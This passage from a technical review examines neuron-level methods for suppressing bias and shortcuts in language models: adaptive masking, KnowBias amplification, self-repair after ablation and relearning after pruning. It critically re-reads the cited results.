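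The method needs no retraining of the reward model, and its 500 examples are easy to obtain because a program can count the surface features. But a high correlation doesn't show that a neuron causes the bias. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so a neuron that correlates with length may also correlate with useful detail, and fixing its activation would suppress both signals.

### Suppression that changes during a conversation

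A model can give a neutral answer to a question on its own and a stereotyped one after several turns of leading conversation. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, therefore adjust the suppression at each turn. They use integrated gradients to find MLP neurons that contribute to biased answers, and distinguish between the influence of the current turn and that of earlier ones. They then multiply the neurons' activations by a gate

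g = σ(S + 0.8C)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). S is a bias score for the turn, from 0 to 1, and C measures how far biased associations persist from earlier turns.

As printed, the gate formula lets neurons keep more of their activation when the bias is worse. If C is 0.5, a mildly biased turn with S = 0.2 gives g = 0.65, and a strongly biased one with S = 0.8 gives g = 0.77. The researchers write that biased neurons should have gates near zero, so the code may use 1 − g, which gives 0.35 and 0.23. Even then, the gate would halve the activations on a turn with no bias. The neurons could return to normal only if the masking switched off below some threshold, which the researchers also describe.

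The table shows the percentage of biased answers from Mistral-7B in four kinds of dialogue from FairMT-Bench.

| Kind of dialogue | Unchanged | Static pruning | Adaptive masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| References back to earlier turns | 42.1 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| Questions scattered over several turns | 57.1 | 43.4 | 32.7 |
| Negative feedback from the user | 67.0 | 35.8 | 19.1 |
| Fixed answer format | 35.8 | 25.5 | 8.5 |

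Adaptive masking did clearly better here, but less consistently on single questions. On BBQ's gender questions, for example, Mistral's bias score was 42.8 without intervention, 21.5 with static pruning and 26.4 with adaptive masking.

Nadeem and colleagues also compared the quality of the answers. Static pruning scored 0.61 for retaining knowledge and 0.65 for coherence, while adaptive masking scored 0.93 and 0.90. This supports the idea that the same neurons are useful when the conversation isn't biased, but the comparison doesn't include the unchanged model, so it doesn't show how much adaptive masking lowers quality. GPT-3.5 was also the main judge for both the bias scores that guide the masking and the final evaluation. The masking could therefore have adapted to how GPT-3.5 scores answers, although two people checked a fifth of the samples and mostly agreed with each other.

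The time added per turn depends on where the bias score comes from. The reported overhead of about 1.3 milliseconds per turn covers only computing and applying the gate. In the main description, the method calculates a new score at every turn, but according to an appendix, the judge runs only in advance and the model later applies stored masks. Without a new score, the method would need another way to detect that a turn is biased.

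### Strengthening neurons instead

Pan and colleagues propose KnowBias, which amplifies neurons that help a model recognise stereotypes and leaves the neurons behind those stereotypes alone. They find the neurons to amplify with yes/no questions such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?", where the expected answer is "No". They score MLP neurons by integrated gradients on the probability of the expected answer, as Dai and colleagues did for facts. They keep neurons that score highly on enough of the questions, combine the sets for gender, race and religion, and multiply each selected neuron's activation by a factor λ greater than 1.

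Amplifying a neuron can change the running state as much as pruning it. Amplification adds a further (λ − 1) × a × v, so with λ = 2 the change is exactly as large as the change from zeroing the neuron, but in the opposite direction. It also strengthens a polysemantic neuron's other uses. However, it preserves the information in the activation, which zeroing erases.

KnowBias had the best average rank among eight methods on measures of bias in all three models tested. In Qwen-3-4B, it moved the CrowS-Pairs score for religion from 0.722 to 0.596 (0.5 is ideal), whereas CRISPR had made almost no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, KnowBias moved the same score away from the ideal, from 0.573 to 0.621.

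Some of the apparent improvements are also questionable. In one StereoSet example about an Eritrean man, the unchanged model gave a probability of 0.84 to a continuation in which the man takes food to a homeless shelter, and 0.11 to one in which he looks for a car to steal. After amplification, both were at 0.50. StereoSet's score rewards equal preference, so this counts as an improvement, even though the stereotyped continuation became more than four times as likely.

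The side costs were smaller than CRISPR's worst losses, but they didn't disappear. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after amplification.

| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 51.0 → 53.5 | 57.8 → 54.9 | 77.8 → 74.0 |
| Balanced COPA | 60.7 → 57.7 | 71.3 → 67.8 | 86.2 → 84.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.1 → 71.9 | 76.1 → 73.7 | 96.4 → 94.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.3 → 56.8 | 61.1 → 58.4 | 87.8 → 85.5 |

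Accuracy fell in nine of the twelve comparisons. The paper marks relative losses of at least 5% as notable and finds none for KnowBias, but four of the losses are between 4.8% and 5.0%.

The method needs very little data. The researchers wrote 225 questions, but 45 worked nearly as well. Neurons found with questions about race also improved StereoSet's combined score for gender from 0.700 to 0.855, so the effect extends beyond the group in the questions. Amplifying the same number of random neurons was much less effective. After the search, running the model takes almost no extra computation, and an engineer could make the change permanent by multiplying each selected neuron's outgoing vector by λ.

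KnowBias depends on the model's existing knowledge that stereotypes are wrong, and on a few neurons through which this knowledge affects its answers. There may be no such neurons for other shortcuts. A model that copies a label in the vowel-counting task might correctly answer "No" when asked whether the number of vowels in "Octopus" depends on the previous examples, but strengthening the neurons behind that "No" wouldn't necessarily help it count the vowels.

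## Whether removed behaviour comes back

A model can regain a pruned behaviour in two ways. Other parts of the model may compensate for the missing neurons within the same forward pass (a single run of the model over a text), which makes the pruning less effective from the start. The model may also relearn the behaviour during further training, even if the pruning worked at first.

### The Hydra effect

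In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family compensates when one layer is disrupted. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output and let the later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose useful input.

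When researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 in a DeepMind language model, attention layer 20 raised the top answer's logit more than before. Late MLP layers, which often lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. DeepMind trained the model without dropout, so this compensation can't be explained by the earlier idea that dropout trains a network to cope without some of its units.

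For a single neuron, the integrated-gradients score equals the effect of zeroing it while later layers recompute, so the score already includes any compensation by those layers. This makes it the right estimate for pruning one neuron, but a poor guide to how much each neuron contributes to a shortcut. Suppose neuron A adds 1 to a copied label's logit, and later layers would restore 0.7 of that if A were zeroed. Neuron B adds 0.4, and later layers would restore none of it. A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.4, so B ranks first even though A contributes more than twice as much.

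Compensation can also lower the side cost of pruning, because later layers may make up for a neuron's useful work too.

### Repair or released opposition

McGrath and colleagues replaced whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They found compensation for many heads in later layers, but it was partial and irregular. For the same head, the compensation ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the original effect on others.

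Part of the recovery is a side effect of normalisation. The model divides its final state by a measure of the state's size before it computes the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the state, so the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of the recovery to this, though they warn against reading the figure as precise. Zeroing a head's output can trigger the effect more reliably than replacing it with the head's output from other text. For one head in Pythia-160M, zeroing shrank the state on every token where the head mattered most, and replacement did so on 91% of them.

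Another part comes from neurons that were opposing the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Which neurons oppose the head varies from text to text. For one head, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so there may be no fixed set of backups to prune.

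Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that released opposition explains self-repair in general. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two MLP neurons that accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict on true and false statements. They moved these neurons' activations in steps towards the values for a matching statement with the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later unit to the right verdict roughly followed a straight line:

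contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. If own is 0.1 and γ is −0.3, the unit contributes −0.2 normally and +0.1 at λ = 0. The unit's opposition fades in proportion to the signal, rather than the unit switching on at a threshold. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Slopes also tended to be steeper where the weights connected the two units more strongly, so some compensation may be predictable before pruning.

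The evidence covers one task and one output position, so it doesn't settle the question for all self-repair. The behaviour partly survives a cut under either explanation, so the immediate result is much the same.

Parts of a model also often seem to counteract each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. When they removed the previous layer's output, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the same direction as the missing one, though they caution that this may have a different cause from the reversal. GPT-2 doesn't show the reversal, so compensation measured in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to newer models.

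### Backups that score zero

A score computed on the intact model can miss a backup neuron. Suppose a backup neuron's activation is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the activation of a shortcut neuron. When s is 1, the backup's activation is 0, so its integrated-gradients score is P(0) − P(0) = 0. Pruning the shortcut neuron sets s to 0, which raises the backup's activation to 1, and the shortcut may continue.

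In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point and test a remedy on attention heads. In GPT-2 small, three heads copy the right name when the model completes a sentence about two people. Removing all three lowered the right name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads had increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

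Their score for a candidate head is

score = effect of removing it after the first cut − effect of removing it from the intact model

The score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. In a broader set of tests, the rank correlation between the score and measured repair averaged 0.12, so the method is much less reliable where nobody has already mapped the backups. A simpler precaution is to recalculate every neuron's score after each cut, as Pochinkov and Schoots did.

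Gradients can also be misleading within an attention layer. The weights a head gives to earlier tokens add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. If those tokens carry similar information, the output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient can then be close to zero even for a token that matters.

Removing several components together can do far more damage than their separate effects suggest. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to sort numbers and removed components that had large gradients but seemed unimportant. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The paper describes this as 14 times the expected damage, but that figure is the joint drop divided by the average drop for one component,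 not by the sum of the individual drops.

Shilov and colleagues measured redundancy among MLP neurons directly by removing every combination of the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average KL divergence for some of these combinations.

| "An" neurons removed | Divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
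| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing the layer-14 neuron alone made almost no difference, even though it is the strongest on its own. By contrast, removing one particular neuron from the group that copies a name from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The researchers had already silenced nearly all the other MLP neurons in the layers concerned, so these results show only how well the rest of each group compensates for a removed neuron. In the full model, neurons outside the group might compensate for the critical copying neuron.

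### Relearning a pruned concept

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied what happens when training continues after pruning. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, pruned the top half, and retrained on the same task. The neurons they pruned appear to be entries of the running state, not hidden units of MLP layers.

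The table gives F1 scores across all kinds of names. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names the model finds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs later | 8 epochs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
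| DistilGPT2, random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered nearly all its lost performance within two epochs of further training. DistilGPT2 ended up better than before pruning, but this may be due to the extra training, since the original model had only three epochs. Pruning random neurons harmed DistilGPT2 more than pruning the place-name neurons, and recovery took longer. F1 didn't pass its original level until the eighth epoch. Lo and colleagues conclude that rapid recovery is specific to pruning concept neurons, but the randomly pruned model may have taken longer because it had lost more performance.

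Lo and colleagues tracked where the concept reappeared using each neuron's saliency, its rank by response to place names. In DistilBERT, the last layer initially held the largest share of highly ranked neurons (22%). After retraining, it held 9%, and layer 4 of 6 held the most (20%). In GPT-2, the share fell in layers 8 to 11 and rose in layers 1 to 4, but it also rose in the last layer, from 0.8% to 11.2%.

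The paper reports a similar shift to earlier layers in DistilGPT2, but it gives the last layer's share in the intact model as 25.8% in one place and 7.0% in another. The other layers' figures suggest that one table has its "before" and "after" columns swapped. If so, the last layer's share rose from about 8% to 26%, and the concept moved towards later layers instead.

Lo and colleagues also compared the five words that best characterised each neuron's responses before and after retraining. They averaged the word vectors in each set and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In DistilBERT, neurons that came to represent place names tended to have represented something similar before. One neuron originally responded to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its top words included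 "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic".

The researchers conclude that neurons become more polysemantic as they combine the relearned concept with their old ones. The examples fit this conclusion, but five words per neuron give only a rough picture, and similarity doesn't measure how many separate uses a neuron has. The researchers also caution that the link between a neuron's old concept and its new one isn't precise.

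### Why a second cut could cost more

If a shortcut returns in neurons that already carry useful features, removing it again means cutting those neurons. In a layer of three neurons, for example, neuron 1 might carry only the shortcut, neuron 2 useful feature A, and neuron 3 useful feature B. We prune neuron 1, and retraining spreads the shortcut equally over the other two, in the direction (0, 1/√2, 1/√2). Deleting a neuron lowers a feature's reading by the square of the feature's entry for that neuron, as in the earlier triangle example. The table gives each feature's reading when that feature appears alone.

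| Stage | Shortcut | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pruning neuron 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After retraining | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After also pruning neuron 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| After also pruning neurons 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first cut removes the shortcut without harming anything else, but the second has to destroy both useful features to do the same. In real models, the first cut rarely avoids all damage, and a shortcut could also return in a neuron that does little else, in which case the second cut would do little harm. Lo and colleagues' evidence points to the more damaging case, but their experiment doesn't include a second cut. They suggest that developers may need to keep editing a model throughout retraining, in which case the damage could accumulate.

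### Whether a pruned shortcut would return

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that prunes shortcut neurons, trains the model further and then tests whether the shortcut has returned. Ali and colleagues, in their work on detrimental neurons, present pruning as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning, so their proposed repair doesn't include further training.

The place-name results may overstate the risk that removed shortcuts return, because the models were small and the retraining task directly rewarded recognising place names. A larger size alone probably doesn't prevent recovery, since *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved clearly at maths and coding when fine-tuned after pruning. But, as with place names, those skills were useful for the new training data.

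A shortcut may return only if the new data reinforce it. Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models relied entirely on the misleading cue only when every fine-tuning example contained it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that rules suppressed by fine-tuning, without any pruning, returned when the network was trained on data that contained them again. This took more steps the longer the rules had been suppressed. Copying a label is often correct, so ordinary examples could well reinforce it again.

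The way an engineer zeroes the weights also matters. In their copying study, Ali and colleagues zeroed only the gate vector g in Llama models, leaving w and v intact. If d is the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP layer's output, the gradient for the gate at one token position is

∂L/∂g = ½ × (w · x) × (v · d) × x

If the engineer zeroes only a neuron's output vector, that vector's gradient is generally not zero, so ordinary training can switch the neuron back on with its old w and v still in place. If the engineer zeroes all three vectors, their gradients are all zero and the neuron stays off. Holding the gate at zero during training would also keep it off, but neither method stops other neurons from learning the shortcut.

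One way to discourage a removed shortcut from returning is to include the pruned model in training. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) trains an image classifier alongside a copy that lacks the neurons most involved in memorising misleading patterns. The two models share all other weights, and an extra loss term compares them. In the best reported setting, accuracy on the worst-performing group reached 80.9%, 16.9 points higher than with ordinary training. However, the full model keeps the critical neurons, so this doesn't test whether a shortcut returns after they are permanently removed.
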